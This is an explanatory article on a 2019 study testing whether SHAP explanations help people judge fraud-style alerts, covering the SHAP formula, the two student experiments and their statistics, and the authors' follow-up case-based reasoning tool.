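# Mykola Pechenizkiy on testing SHAP explanations with human users

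## SHAP explanations, alerts and three ways to evaluate an explanation

Mykola Pechenizkiy is a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands, where he holds the Data Mining chair and directs the Center for Safe AI. He mainly works on predictive analytics, especially on data that change over time, with applications in industry, medicine and education. In 2019 he, Hilde Weerts (then a student at Eindhoven) and Werner van Ipenburg of the Dutch bank Rabobank published a test of SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions of a machine-learning model. SHAP splits a prediction into shares and assigns one share to each piece of information that went into it. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reported no measurable gain when human participants used these explanations to judge whether the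 model got a case right.

### The analyst and the alert

A bank's fraud model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, here "fraud" and "not fraud". When it labels a payment as fraud, a fraud analyst gets an alert and has to decide whether it is a true positive (real fraud) or a false positive (an honest customer doing something unusual). Weerts and her co-authors call this task alert processing. Doctors do much the same when they check a model's proposed diagnosis.

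The analyst's day consists of many small investigations. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal for automating part of the work, lists the steps: retrieve the relevant data, look for anomalous events and familiar patterns, and document the reasoning that supports the verdict. At the company described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), analysts review only the transactions with a risk score between 500 and 617, a band chosen because the model is least certain there. They can approve a transaction and risk letting fraud through, reject it and risk blocking a legitimate customer, or escalate it to a senior colleague, which takes much longer but is more likely to produce the right decision.

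The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on the system. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) cites industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts in money-laundering and trade surveillance are false, but those alerts come from fixed rules rather than trained classifiers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that the share of genuine alerts in a live system for finding money mules (people whose accounts pass on criminal money) rose from 61% to over 89% after a new model was introduced. The time spent on each case is even less clear. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, uses a median of six minutes and labels the figure an assumption with no public source.

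### What a confidence score leaves open

Next to the alert, the analyst often sees a confidence score, which is the model's estimated probability that the case is positive. The score helps the analyst decide which alert to open first. The analyst can take a score of 0.80 literally only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 cases with that score are positive. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, as Weerts and colleagues point out, so the actual number of frauds in 100 such cases might be 60 or 95.

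Because fraud is rare, bad calibration is easy to miss. A developer can check a million ordinary payments and find the scores nearly perfect on average, while the scores of the few hundred most suspicious payments, the only ones the analyst sees, are far too high.

Even with perfect calibration, a hundred alerts at 0.80 contain about twenty false alarms, and the score doesn't distinguish them from the other eighty, which is why explanations are of interest. Rabobank, whose specific interests included fraud detection, was a partner in RATE-Analytics, a research project with the insurer Achmea and the universities of Tilburg and Eindhoven. Looking back on the project in *RATE-Analytics*, Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk (2024) argue that a prediction score alone is not a sufficient basis for high-stakes decisions, and that explanations can help decision-makers verify how a model behaves.

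### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP stands for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowing from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups who earn something together. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate each player's fair share of the group's earnings, given what every smaller group would have earned. In SHAP, the sum to divide is the prediction, and the players are features, the separate inputs to a model, such as the amount of a payment or the hour at which the customer sent it.

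For feature $i$ of a case $x$, the SHAP value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features, and $S$ runs over every group of features that leaves out $i$. The term $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the feature values in $S$ are known. The square bracket is the change in that output when $i$ joins the group. The fraction weights this change by the proportion of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore gives the average change in the prediction when $i$ is revealed, taken over every order in which the features can be revealed one at a time.

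Suppose a model uses two features. Feature A is "the recipient's account is new" and feature B is "the customer paid at 3 a.m." With neither known, the model outputs 0.20, the base value. It outputs 0.50 with only A known, 0.30 with only B known, and 0.80 with both known.

| Order | Change when A appears | Change when B appears |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
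| B first, then A | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The base value and the shares add up to the prediction (0.20 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.80). Alone, A adds 0.30 and B adds 0.10. Together they add 0.60, because a new account and an odd hour are more suspicious in combination. The averaging splits the extra 0.20 equally between them.

The Shapley calculation considers every order of the features because changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), who used Shapley values to explain predictions before SHAP had its name, give an example in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*. A model outputs 1 if either of two features is 1, and both are 1 in the case being explained. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 1, so the simpler method gives both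 zero credit, even though the prediction depends on nothing else. If each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the Shapley calculation starts from a base value of 0.75 and gives each feature 0.125.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature shares, only this one meets three conditions: the shares add up to the output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The shares can take a long time to compute because the number of feature groups doubles with each added feature. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a faster method for models built from decision trees. It explains a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features in 0.08 seconds, which is fast enough for an analyst's queue.

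SHAP has a strong theory and runs quickly, but its formula doesn't include the true outcome of the case. If the customer with the 3 a.m. payment was a night-shift nurse paying a new landlord, the SHAP values are still 0.40 and 0.20, and they exactly explain a wrong prediction. To catch the mistake, an analyst has to compare the explanation with their own knowledge of what fraud and honest customers look like. Theorems about SHAP can't establish whether people are able to do this.

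### Three levels of evaluation

The usual reference on how to evaluate explanations is Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with expert users doing their real task, or a shortened version of it. For fraud alerts, that means fraud analysts working on real transactions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, which is how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task. Good results are strong evidence because the study directly tests what the system is for. However, these studies take up the time of highly trained people and need careful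 design to keep other influences out.

Human-grounded evaluation uses real people but simplifies the task. Lay participants can do it, so studies are cheaper and can draw on a larger pool of people. A researcher might ask participants which of two explanations is better, have them predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or ask what would have to change for the output to flip. Such experiments suit general questions about the quality of explanations. Their weakness is that the results may not carry over to the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim list it as an open problem which factors a simple task must preserve to keep the essence of the real one.

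Functionally grounded evaluation involves no participants. The researcher scores explanations with a formal measure, such as how few features they mention. This costs the least and avoids the approvals that experiments on people require, and it may be the only decent option when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. But a good score is informative only if studies with people have already shown that the measure tracks what people need. Weerts and colleagues object that claims about usefulness often rest on measures that nobody has checked in this way. Their own study is human-grounded, since its participants were mostly students and the alerts they processed were simplified.

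### Earlier tests of SHAP on people

Some evidence from human users already existed for SHAP by 2019. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had run a forward simulation with 122 computer science students. Each student got seven example cases with a model's predictions and had at most eight minutes to work out, with pencil and paper, what the model would predict for four more. In one of the two problems, the model predicted how many times per minute a cricket chirps from the insect's length, the humidity and the temperature, though only the temperature mattered. Students first did a round without explanations, then a round in which the examples showed each feature's contribution.

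Students in every group made significantly smaller prediction errors when they saw the contributions. For 56 students, the second round repeated the first problem, so practice could account for some of their gain. The other 66 switched to a different problem and still did better. The explained round always came second, so they may have improved partly by getting used to the task, but Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought this unlikely because the tasks were so short and simple. The results are decent evidence that Shapley-style contributions help people understand what a model does.

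The students' results are not evidence about alerts, because the students had to guess the model's output. A fraud analyst already knows that the model has marked the payment as positive, and has to work out whether the model is right. Someone could predict a fraud model's output perfectly and still agree with every one of its false alarms.

The other line of evidence concerns whether SHAP divides credit the way people would. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people, recruited online, a small decision tree for the risk of a disease, in which having both fever and cough raises a patient's risk from 20 to 80. Asked how much of the 60-point rise belonged to each symptom, people most often split it equally, as SHAP does. In the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee had asked 30 people to divide a sickness score and 52 people to divide a prize among three men. The men had scored 5, 4 and 0, and the prize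 equalled the best individual score. Shapley's rule pays them $3, $2 and nothing. In both tests, human answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods. A later experiment in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), with 33 people and four simple models, found agreement in all twelve cases.

These participants could see the whole model, which had two or three inputs, and nobody asked them whether its output was true. They confirmed that the way SHAP divides the output among the inputs feels fair. That is worth having, but a natural-looking breakdown could also make a false alarm more convincing to an analyst. Weerts and colleagues accept both kinds of result as evidence that people can interpret SHAP, but say this does not directly imply that SHAP is useful for processing alerts.

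### Three hypotheses

They therefore wrote three hypotheses about how SHAP might help with alerts, compared with showing the confidence score alone. All three depend on how reasonable the explanation looks to the user.

The first concerns task effectiveness, the proportion of alerts that a person classifies correctly. If an explanation attributes much of a fraud prediction to a feature that the analyst considers harmless, the analyst has grounds to doubt the alert. An explanation can also draw attention to a telling detail that the analyst would have missed. Both should improve accuracy. However, this helps analysts catch only errors that come with strange explanations, and the explanation for the night-shift nurse's payment is sensible.

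The second hypothesis is about speed. An analyst who sees at once which feature values drove the prediction, and finds them plausible, may close the case sooner. The authors expected this only for cases with a sufficiently large number of features, because a case that fits on a few lines takes little searching anyway.

The third hypothesis is about mental effort, which participants report on a nine-point scale. It draws on the idea from cognitive load theory that working memory can hold only a limited amount at once. With few features, SHAP values are extra material to read and might make the task harder. With many features, the case no longer fits in working memory, and the explanation could help by narrowing attention to the few that matter, but not if those features look wrong to the analyst.

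## The two experiments and what they found

Weerts and colleagues tested their three hypotheses in two experiments with 159 participants in total, nearly all of them students. They needed topics that participants knew well enough to notice an odd explanation, but where the right answer wasn't obvious, so they chose income for the first experiment and school grades for the second.

### Experiment 1: income

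The first experiment used the Adult data set, a standard collection of census records. The authors trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict from five features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An alert was a person the model predicted to earn more than that. The participants were 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine-learning course. For each alert, they said whether the model was right and rated their mental effort on the nine-point scale.

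Students always saw the person's feature values, the model's confidence score and the base value. For some alerts they also saw the SHAP values.

Round 1 measured mental effort. Students processed five alerts without SHAP values and five different alerts with them. Round 2 measured accuracy. Students judged each of ten alerts first without SHAP values and then with them, when they could change their answer. Because the same alerts appeared in both conditions, a particularly hard one couldn't favour either condition.

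Students were right 59% of the time without SHAP values and 61% of the time with them. The authors compared the two results with McNemar's test, which ignores answers whose correctness didn't change and checks whether improvements outnumber declines by more than chance would produce. The p-value was 0.346, so a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time if SHAP made no difference.

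Based on the published test statistics, about 74 of the 978 pairs of answers went from wrong to right and about 62 went from right to wrong. Students revised about one answer in seven after seeing the SHAP values, and nearly half of those revisions were mistakes. The net gain was about 12 answers, or 1.2 percentage points (rounding makes the gap between 59% and 61% look larger).

### How an equivalence test works

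A p-value of 0.346 doesn't show that SHAP has no effect. As Lakens explained in *Equivalence Tests* (2017), a study can miss a real effect because it has too few data. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. One test checks whether the data contradict a true gain as large as the margin, and a second does the same for a true loss of that size. If the data contradict both, the researcher can conclude that the true difference is smaller than the margin.

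For accuracy, Weerts and colleagues set the equivalence margin at five percentage points in either direction. The observed gain was more than three standard errors below a five-point gain and more than five above a five-point loss. Both tests gave p-values below 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had adopted because they were running many tests. Taken at face value, the data are consistent with a true effect between a loss of about one point and a gain of about three and a half. Mental effort averaged 4.81 with SHAP values and 4.74 without, a difference that also passed an equivalence test with a margin of half a point.

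The conclusion depends on the margin, so the choice of margin should be justified. *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to these methods, gives an example from research on lower back pain. Clinicians use 9 mm on a 100 mm scale as the smallest difference that matters, because that is where patients begin to say they feel "slightly better". The SHAP study gives no comparable reason for choosing five points. A three-point gain would fall inside the margin, but a bank with 10,000 alerts a month might value 300 more correct decisions. The study also describes its tests as post hoc, whereas Lakens recommends fixing the margin in advance.

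### How far to trust the first result

The accuracy test assumes the 978 pairs are independent, but they came from 102 students and only ten alerts. One misleading explanation could push up to a hundred answers in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the calculated one. The published figures imply that the equivalence result would fail at the 0.005 threshold if the standard error were about a quarter larger, and at the more usual 0.05 threshold if it nearly doubled. We can be fairly confident that SHAP made little difference to average accuracy on these ten alerts, but it is much less certain that the same would hold for ten others.

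The order of the tasks is another problem, because in round 2 students always answered first without the SHAP values and then with them. A second look may help by itself, in which case even 1.2 points overstates the benefit of SHAP. Or students may have been reluctant to change their first answer, which would hide some of the benefit. They had also seen five SHAP explanations in round 1 and may have remembered which features moved the model's scores. If so, their answers "without SHAP" already reflected some of what they had learned from SHAP.

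The result for mental effort is weaker. Round 1 used different alerts with and without SHAP, so the effect of SHAP can't be separated from any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Students also found two of the five SHAP alerts significantly easier than the rest, and the authors dropped both before comparing the averages. They reasoned that some alerts might need much more effort than others with or without SHAP. But SHAP may have made these two easier, and dropping them could only raise the average effort for SHAP alerts. If the two had scored one point below the other three, keeping them would have lowered that average from 4.81 to 4.41, below the 4.74 for alerts without SHAP.

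An accuracy of about 60% is also hard to interpret. The authors don't report how many of the ten alerts were true positives, so we can't tell whether a student who accepted every alert would have done better or worse. Perhaps nobody could have done much better with the five facts shown about each person, because if those facts don't separate true from false positives, an explanation of the model won't either.

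### Experiment 2: school grades

The second experiment fixed several of these problems. It used records of mathematics pupils at two Portuguese secondary schools. The authors trained another random forest to predict whether a pupil would reach the pass mark, this time from 13 features, such as absences and previous failures. The 57 participants were mainly graduate and PhD students in computer science or data science with a basic knowledge of SHAP.

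This time the authors used a crossover design. They randomly divided participants into two groups and split the alerts into two sets, A and B. One group saw set A with SHAP values and set B without them, and the other group saw the reverse. Every alert therefore had answers from people who saw its SHAP values and from people who didn't, and nobody judged the same alert twice. Participants had all the information from the start, which the authors considered closer to real alert processing, and wrote down their reasoning straight after each alert.

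To measure how reasonable the explanations looked, the authors ran a pretest with 20 other students. For each of 20 cases, about half of the students marked whether they thought each feature value made the positive outcome more likely, less likely or neither. The authors calculated how well these judgments correlated with the SHAP values, giving more weight to the features with the largest positive and negative values. The correlation was rarely far below zero. In most cases the model was right and the correlation was above 0.20, which the authors call strong agreement, though 0.20 is a low threshold.

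The pretest suggests that few of the explanations looked absurd. This is a good sign for the model, but it weakened the experiment because there were few cases where a SHAP explanation could expose a false positive.

The authors analysed the answers with mixed models, regressions that allow for differences between people (and, for accuracy, between alerts). The estimates, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

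| Effect | Accuracy (log-odds of a correct answer) | Mental effort (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values shown | 0.12 (−0.71 to 0.96) | 0.27 (−0.11 to 0.65) |
| Agreement with intuition | −7.17 (−13.47 to −0.87) | −0.35 (−1.85 to 1.15) |
| Extra effect of SHAP as agreement rises | 0.70 (−1.98 to 3.38) | −0.94 (printed as −1.16 to 0.272) |

None of these effects met the 0.005 threshold, but the interval for SHAP's effect on accuracy is so wide that the data are compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. It runs from about half to about 2.6 times the odds of a correct answer without SHAP (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Someone who is right 60% of the time without SHAP could be right anywhere from 42% to 80% of the time with it.

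Weerts and colleagues ran no equivalence tests on the second experiment. In Lakens's terms, its accuracy result is undetermined, because the data neither show a difference nor rule out one that matters. The mental effort result is also undetermined under the first experiment's half-point margin, because the interval reaches 0.65. Weerts and colleagues say that their null result is probably due to a small effect rather than a lack of data, but they base this only on the first experiment's equivalence tests. The second experiment is better designed, but its accuracy estimate is too imprecise to confirm the first experiment's result.

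One interval in the table is almost certainly a misprint. It is printed as −1.16 to 0.272 around an estimate of −0.94, but intervals of this kind normally extend equally far on both sides of the estimate. A lower limit of −2.16 would make it symmetric and match the reported p-value of 0.129. The estimate is in the direction of the third hypothesis, that SHAP reduces effort more when the explanation matches intuition, but the corrected interval still includes zero.

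The authors state that they can draw no conclusion about speed, because the measured times violated the assumptions of the statistical model even after transformation. Yet in their summary of experiment 2, they list speed with accuracy and effort as showing no significant difference. They are more careful in the paper's final conclusions, where they mention only accuracy and effort.

### How reasoning can change while accuracy does not

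The written comments show that participants paid attention to the SHAP values. After the first experiment, students discussed the round 2 alerts in small groups and submitted 22 reports on how one could have distinguished true from false positives. The authors coded every piece of evidence in these reports. Groups relied most on the feature values themselves, then on the confidence score. Their reliance on the score worried the authors because such scores are often poorly calibrated. Some groups also mentioned the known outcome of a similar case.

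The groups usually used the SHAP values to judge the confidence score. They took an explanation that seemed sensible as evidence that the model was right, and mentally adjusted the score when an explanation seemed odd. One group saw that a positive capital gain had lowered a person's score, found this counter-intuitive, and argued that the low score was therefore less reason for doubt. Explanations rarely overturned a group's initial belief. The authors caution that students wrote these reports in hindsight, so the reports may not describe how anyone decided at the time.

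Experiment 2 avoided this problem by collecting reasons after each alert. The authors looked for words that were much more common in one condition than in the other, using a gap of 20 percentage points as the cut-off, and then read the replies behind 20 such words. Some gaps were only differences of wording, such as "study time" against "studytime". Others arose because participants mentioned a feature in order to reject its SHAP value. But in five of the 14 alerts, SHAP did seem to have affected the reasoning:

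| Alert | Feature | SHAP value | Replies that mention it, without SHAP | Replies that mention it, with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Number of absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 11 of 29 (38%) |
| A4 | Previous failure | 0.05 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 11 of 25 (44%) |
| A7 | Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| B3 | Number of absences | 0.04 | 3 of 30 (10%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| B6 | Paid math classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 (4%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |

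Weerts and colleagues conclude that large SHAP values can draw attention to features that people would otherwise ignore. The table supports this only in part. The largest SHAP values in this data set were typically between 0.07 and 0.11, so only two of the five in the table count as large, and the value for paid math classes is close to zero. With so few replies per alert and so many words to compare, chance alone would produce some gaps of 20 points. But all five gaps go in the same direction, and Weerts and colleagues found no alert in which SHAP led people to drop a feature they would otherwise have considered. That would be surprising if the gaps were due only to chance.

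SHAP changed what people thought about, but they didn't get more answers right, partly because the 74 improvements and 62 new mistakes among the revisions in experiment 1 almost cancelled out. SHAP directs attention to whatever moved the model's score. A participant who notices absences will do better if absences really do separate the pupils who pass from those who fail, but may repeat the model's mistake if absences led it to a wrong prediction.

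SHAP also gave participants no new facts about the case. The screen already showed the feature values and the confidence score, and the SHAP values only divided that score among the features. Someone who had accepted an alert because of its high score could now write a more detailed reason without changing their answer.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), an experimental study of how explanations bias decisions, describes a risk of confirmation bias when the causal story an explanation suggests overlaps with what the user already believes. The student groups who treated a sensible explanation as proof of a correct prediction faced this risk, since a false positive often looks exactly like a typical true positive.

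The surprising coefficient of −7.17 may reflect something similar. Participants did worse on alerts where the SHAP values matched human intuition, and an increase of 0.1 in the correlation roughly halved their odds of being right. But the coefficient describes the alerts rather than the effect of showing SHAP values, and the data gave no clear sign that showing them changed the pattern. Perhaps the model and the participants shared mistaken intuitions about some pupils. This is only a possibility, because there were just 14 alerts and the p-value of 0.026 misses the paper's significance threshold.

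### From students to analysts, and the planned follow-ups

The study differs most from its practical question in its choice of participants. Weerts and colleagues write that they cannot conclude that SHAP is useful for "human experts", but they tested students on subjects the students had everyday knowledge of. A fraud analyst has seen thousands of cases and may spot a strange explanation that a student would accept. But the students had studied machine learning, and many analysts would find a SHAP chart harder to read than the students did. SHAP could therefore be more or less useful to fraud analysts than to the students, and only tests with real fraud analysts can show which.

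The authors acknowledge that the number of features is a limitation. Their hypotheses about speed and effort concern cases with many features, and even 13 may be too few. They planned to repeat the experiments with more features.

They also planned to use exceptional model mining to search the existing data for subgroups, such as a certain kind of alert or participant, in which SHAP made an unusually large difference. An average effect near zero could hide a benefit for some people and harm for others. Duivesteijn, in the web profile *Wouter Duivesteijn*, defines the method as a search for subsets of data that behave differently from the whole and that a researcher can describe succinctly. Searching a few thousand answers this way would turn up some striking subgroups by chance, and the authors proposed it as a source of new hypotheses rather than as a test.

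Neither follow-up seems to have appeared. Pechenizkiy's publication record at Eindhoven University of Technology, which extends into 2026, and *Hilde J. P. Weerts*, an online list of Weerts's papers up to 2024, contain no title that matches either plan. The 2024 review of the Rabobank and Achmea project by Collaris and colleagues doesn't include either follow-up among its key results. Pechenizkiy has continued to work on exceptional model mining, for example in a 2024 paper on the mathematical abilities of Finnish primary school children, but apparently hasn't published work applying it to the SHAP data.

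## The follow-up work: similar past cases and what data scientists expect

The outcomes of similar past cases would give a fraud analyst new facts about an alert, whereas SHAP values do not. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a tool built on this idea. It uses case-based reasoning, which means judging a new case by similar past cases whose outcome is known.

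The authors motivate the tool partly with their SHAP study, which they say suggests that SHAP explanations alone don't improve domain experts' decisions. This overstates the result, since the participants were students.

### Retrieving and plotting past cases

The tool first searches a case base, a store of past cases with known outcomes, for the *k* cases most similar to the alert. The analyst chooses *k* with a slider. The tool then shows the alert and these neighbours in a scatter plot, where similar cases lie close together and colour shows each neighbour's true class. An alert looks more trustworthy when it is surrounded by real frauds than by past false positives.

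The positions come from multidimensional scaling, which arranges points on a page so that the distances between them match the calculated distances as closely as possible. The match is only approximate. For example, four cases that all differ equally from one another can't all be the same distance apart on a page.

Jiang and colleagues had already proposed a simpler option in 2018, a "trust score" that divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class. Weerts and colleagues object that users can't check a single number against their own knowledge of the field. The score can also take any value, so novices may not know what counts as high. With the plot, analysts can see how many neighbours support the prediction and how similar they are.

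The plot's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the outcomes in the case base. In money laundering, banks typically don't know the true class of every case, so the authors recommend showing unverified cases in a different colour. Collaris and colleagues describe a related problem in insurance in their review of the Rabobank and Achmea project. Nobody has a definitive record of which policies are fraudulent, so developers usually train models on the judgments of human fraud experts. With labels like these, the plot would show an analyst colleagues' past decisions, including their mistakes.

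Fraud schemes also change, so old cases may be misleading even when they look similar. The authors suggest colouring cases by age or letting analysts filter them by date. Neither would help much with a new scheme, which has no past cases to retrieve.

### Four measures of similarity

The tool needs a definition of "similar". The authors start from the weighted Euclidean distance between two cases $a$ and $b$:

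$$d(w, z_a, z_b) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\,(z_{aj} - z_{bj})^2}$$

Here $z_{aj}$ is the number that describes case $a$ on feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. The four distance functions differ in which numbers they compare and how they weight them:

| Distance function | Numbers compared | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| $d_F$ | Feature values | All 1 |
| $d_S$ | SHAP values | All 1 |
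| $d_G$ | Feature values | Each feature's average absolute SHAP value across the data set |
| $d_L$ | Feature values | Each feature's absolute SHAP value for the alert itself |

Comparing feature values, the obvious way to find similar cases, doesn't account for how the model uses those values. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a decision tree whose first rule tests whether the amount is above $10,000. Two payments that are identical except for a small difference in amount can end up in different branches, so how the model treats one is poor evidence of how it treats the other.

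For example, suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to every payment above $10,000 and 0.10 to all others, and one payment in eight is above that amount. The base value is 0.20, and the amount has a SHAP value of +0.70 for payments above $10,000 and −0.10 for the rest. Payments of $9,900 and $10,100 have almost the same feature values, but their SHAP values differ by 0.80. Weighting the feature values wouldn't fix this, because the $200 difference stays small whatever the weight.

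The SHAP distance has the opposite weakness. It puts payments of $10,100 and $50,000 at distance zero because the model treats them identically, though an analyst may see little resemblance. As a compromise, the two weighted functions compare the facts of the cases but give more weight to the features that matter to the model's prediction.

Because SHAP values add up to the score minus the base value, cases with similar SHAP values also have similar scores. (With $M$ features, two scores can differ by at most $\sqrt{M}$ times the SHAP distance.) The plot therefore shows how often cases were positive when the model gave a similar score for similar reasons. This could help identify the twenty false alarms among a hundred well-calibrated alerts at 0.80. If the model tends to be wrong when its score is based on the hour of the payment and right when it is based on the recipient's account, the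 two kinds of alert will have different neighbours even when their scores are the same.

The bank's data gave some support for this. The authors found that the SHAP explanations of a fraud model fell into relatively few clusters, and that the model performed worse on some groups of transactions than on others. Collaris used a similar idea in StrategyAtlas, a program he developed for his doctoral thesis, which Jarke van Wijk and Pechenizkiy supervised. *With self-learning models, prediction can be explained*, a 2022 news article from Eindhoven University of Technology, describes a StrategyAtlas plot that arranged people by their input data. Two groups that a model treated very differently were thoroughly mixed together in the plot.

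### A simulated analyst

To test the tool, Weerts and colleagues first replaced the analyst with a formula. They assumed that a positive neighbour makes a user more confident in the alert and a negative neighbour makes the user less confident. A user who ignores distance simply takes the share of positive neighbours. A user who pays attention to distance gives each neighbour a weight of one divided by its distance from the alert:

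$$c_i^w = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}\,\mathbf{1}\{y_j = 1\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{d_{ij}}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between alert $i$ and neighbour $j$, and $\mathbf{1}\{y_j = 1\}$ is 1 if the neighbour was truly positive and 0 otherwise. If three neighbours are at distances 0.5, 1 and 2, and only the nearest was a real fraud, their weights are 2, 1 and 0.5, and the simulated user's confidence is 2 / 3.5 = 0.57. Without weights, it is 1/3 = 0.33. If only the farthest neighbour had been a fraud, the weighted confidence would have been 0.14 and the unweighted one still 0.33.

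The authors split each data set into three parts: training data, test data and "production" data, which stood for new cases arriving after the bank had put the model to use. They trained a random forest on the training data and filled the case base with the training and test data. Every production case that the model marked as positive became an alert. For each alert, they calculated the simulated user's confidence and compared it with the model's own confidence score.

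They measured performance with mean average precision, which is higher when real alerts are nearer the top of the list. To calculate average precision, you sort the alerts from highest to lowest score, find the share of alerts that are real up to and including each real one, and average these shares. If the order is real, false, real, the result is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If both real alerts come first, it is 1.

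The authors tried every combination of distance functions for the two steps and averaged the results over values of *k* from 1 to 500. They used three public data sets and one from a major Dutch bank:

| Data set | Simulated user against the model's confidence score | Best distance functions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | Worse on average | SHAP values for both steps |
| Phoneme (speech sounds) | Mostly better | SHAP values for both steps |
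| Churn (customers who leave) | Mostly better | Feature values, plain or locally weighted, for retrieval; locally weighted for the plot |
| The bank's fraud data | Mostly better | SHAP values for both steps |

On Phoneme and the fraud data, the simulated user typically needed at least about 20 neighbours to beat the model's score. This counts against an earlier proposal by Nugent and Cunningham to show users only the most similar case. On Adult, the data set from the first SHAP experiment, the simulated user beat the model only for a narrow range of *k*. Ignoring distance gave the worst results on all four data sets, so a plain list of past cases would probably be less useful than the plot. The authors couldn't fully explain why the best distance function varied between data sets.

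The results for the fraud data are encouraging. They suggest that the outcomes of similar cases contain information about an alert that the model's score misses, and without such information the tool could hardly help anyone. They don't show whether analysts would use that information well, because the simulated user is a formula. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this functionally grounded evaluation. The formula never miscounts, uses exact distances instead of the approximate ones on the page, and can't be swayed by a single striking neighbour. It also ignores everything else an analyst knows, so it could underestimate real analysts as well as overestimate them.

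Another limitation of the simulation is its measure, average precision, which depends only on the order of the alerts. Halving every score would ruin the calibration and leave average precision unchanged. The authors built the tool partly because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, but the simulation can't show whether a plot in which 80% of the neighbours are frauds means an 80% chance of fraud.

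One reason to doubt that it would is that the case base includes the cases on which the model was trained, and a random forest usually scores those more accurately than new ones. Real frauds from the training data will tend to have high scores and honest payments low ones. A new false alarm with a high score may then be matched with real frauds, partly because the forest has learned to give low scores to the honest payments that looked just as suspicious.

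### Four analysts at Rabobank

Weerts and colleagues also showed the tool to four fraud analysts at Rabobank, in individual sessions where the analysts thought out loud as they worked. The dashboard displayed the model's confidence score, a bar chart of the alert's SHAP values and the plot of neighbours. Afterwards the analysts filled in a standard questionnaire with scales for perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use.

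Perceived usefulness averaged 5.64 out of 7, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A second score averaged 5.96, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The paper labels it "perceived utility", but it is almost certainly ease of use. With four people, these averages are very uncertain. If the standard deviation of 1.2 describes differences between the analysts, a 95% confidence interval for usefulness would run from about 3.7, just below the neutral midpoint, to the top of the scale.

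These four participants were real fraud analysts, and neither SHAP experiment included any. But the usability test didn't count correct decisions or compare them with decisions made without the tool. The students might well have rated SHAP as useful too, even without a measurable gain in accuracy. The analysts also saw the plot together with the score and the SHAP chart, so it's hard to say how much of their approval was for the plot.

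The analysts' comments are more informative than their ratings. The researchers report that the plot illustrated intuitions the analysts already had about which fraud detection rules they could trust. The researchers therefore expect the tool to be most valuable for deeper analysis of cases where an analyst has no strong intuition yet, for example after the bank retrains a model and the reasons behind its alerts change. This prediction is plausible, but the sessions showed only that the plot agreed with experienced analysts, and such agreement may not change many decisions.

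### Two meanings of "importance"

An analyst reading the SHAP chart on that dashboard also has to know what its bars mean, and even specialists may get this wrong. Collaris, Weerts, Daphne Miedema, van Wijk and Pechenizkiy studied this in *Characterizing Data Scientists' Mental Models of Local Feature Importance* (2022), a survey of 34 data scientists in industry. A mental model here is a person's own idea of how a technique works.

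The survey grew out of the project with Rabobank and Achmea. Collaris and van Wijk had developed a chart that shows how a feature's contribution changes with its value, and 22 machine-learning and visualization professionals tested it in an online study. Collaris and colleagues recall that this work showed that a small difference between two importance techniques could lead to a large difference in interpretation. In *Data scientists don't always ask questions persistently enough*, a 2022 interview with the university newspaper Cursor, Collaris and Weerts say they also wrote the paper out of frustration, because many people use "feature importance" for two quite different things.

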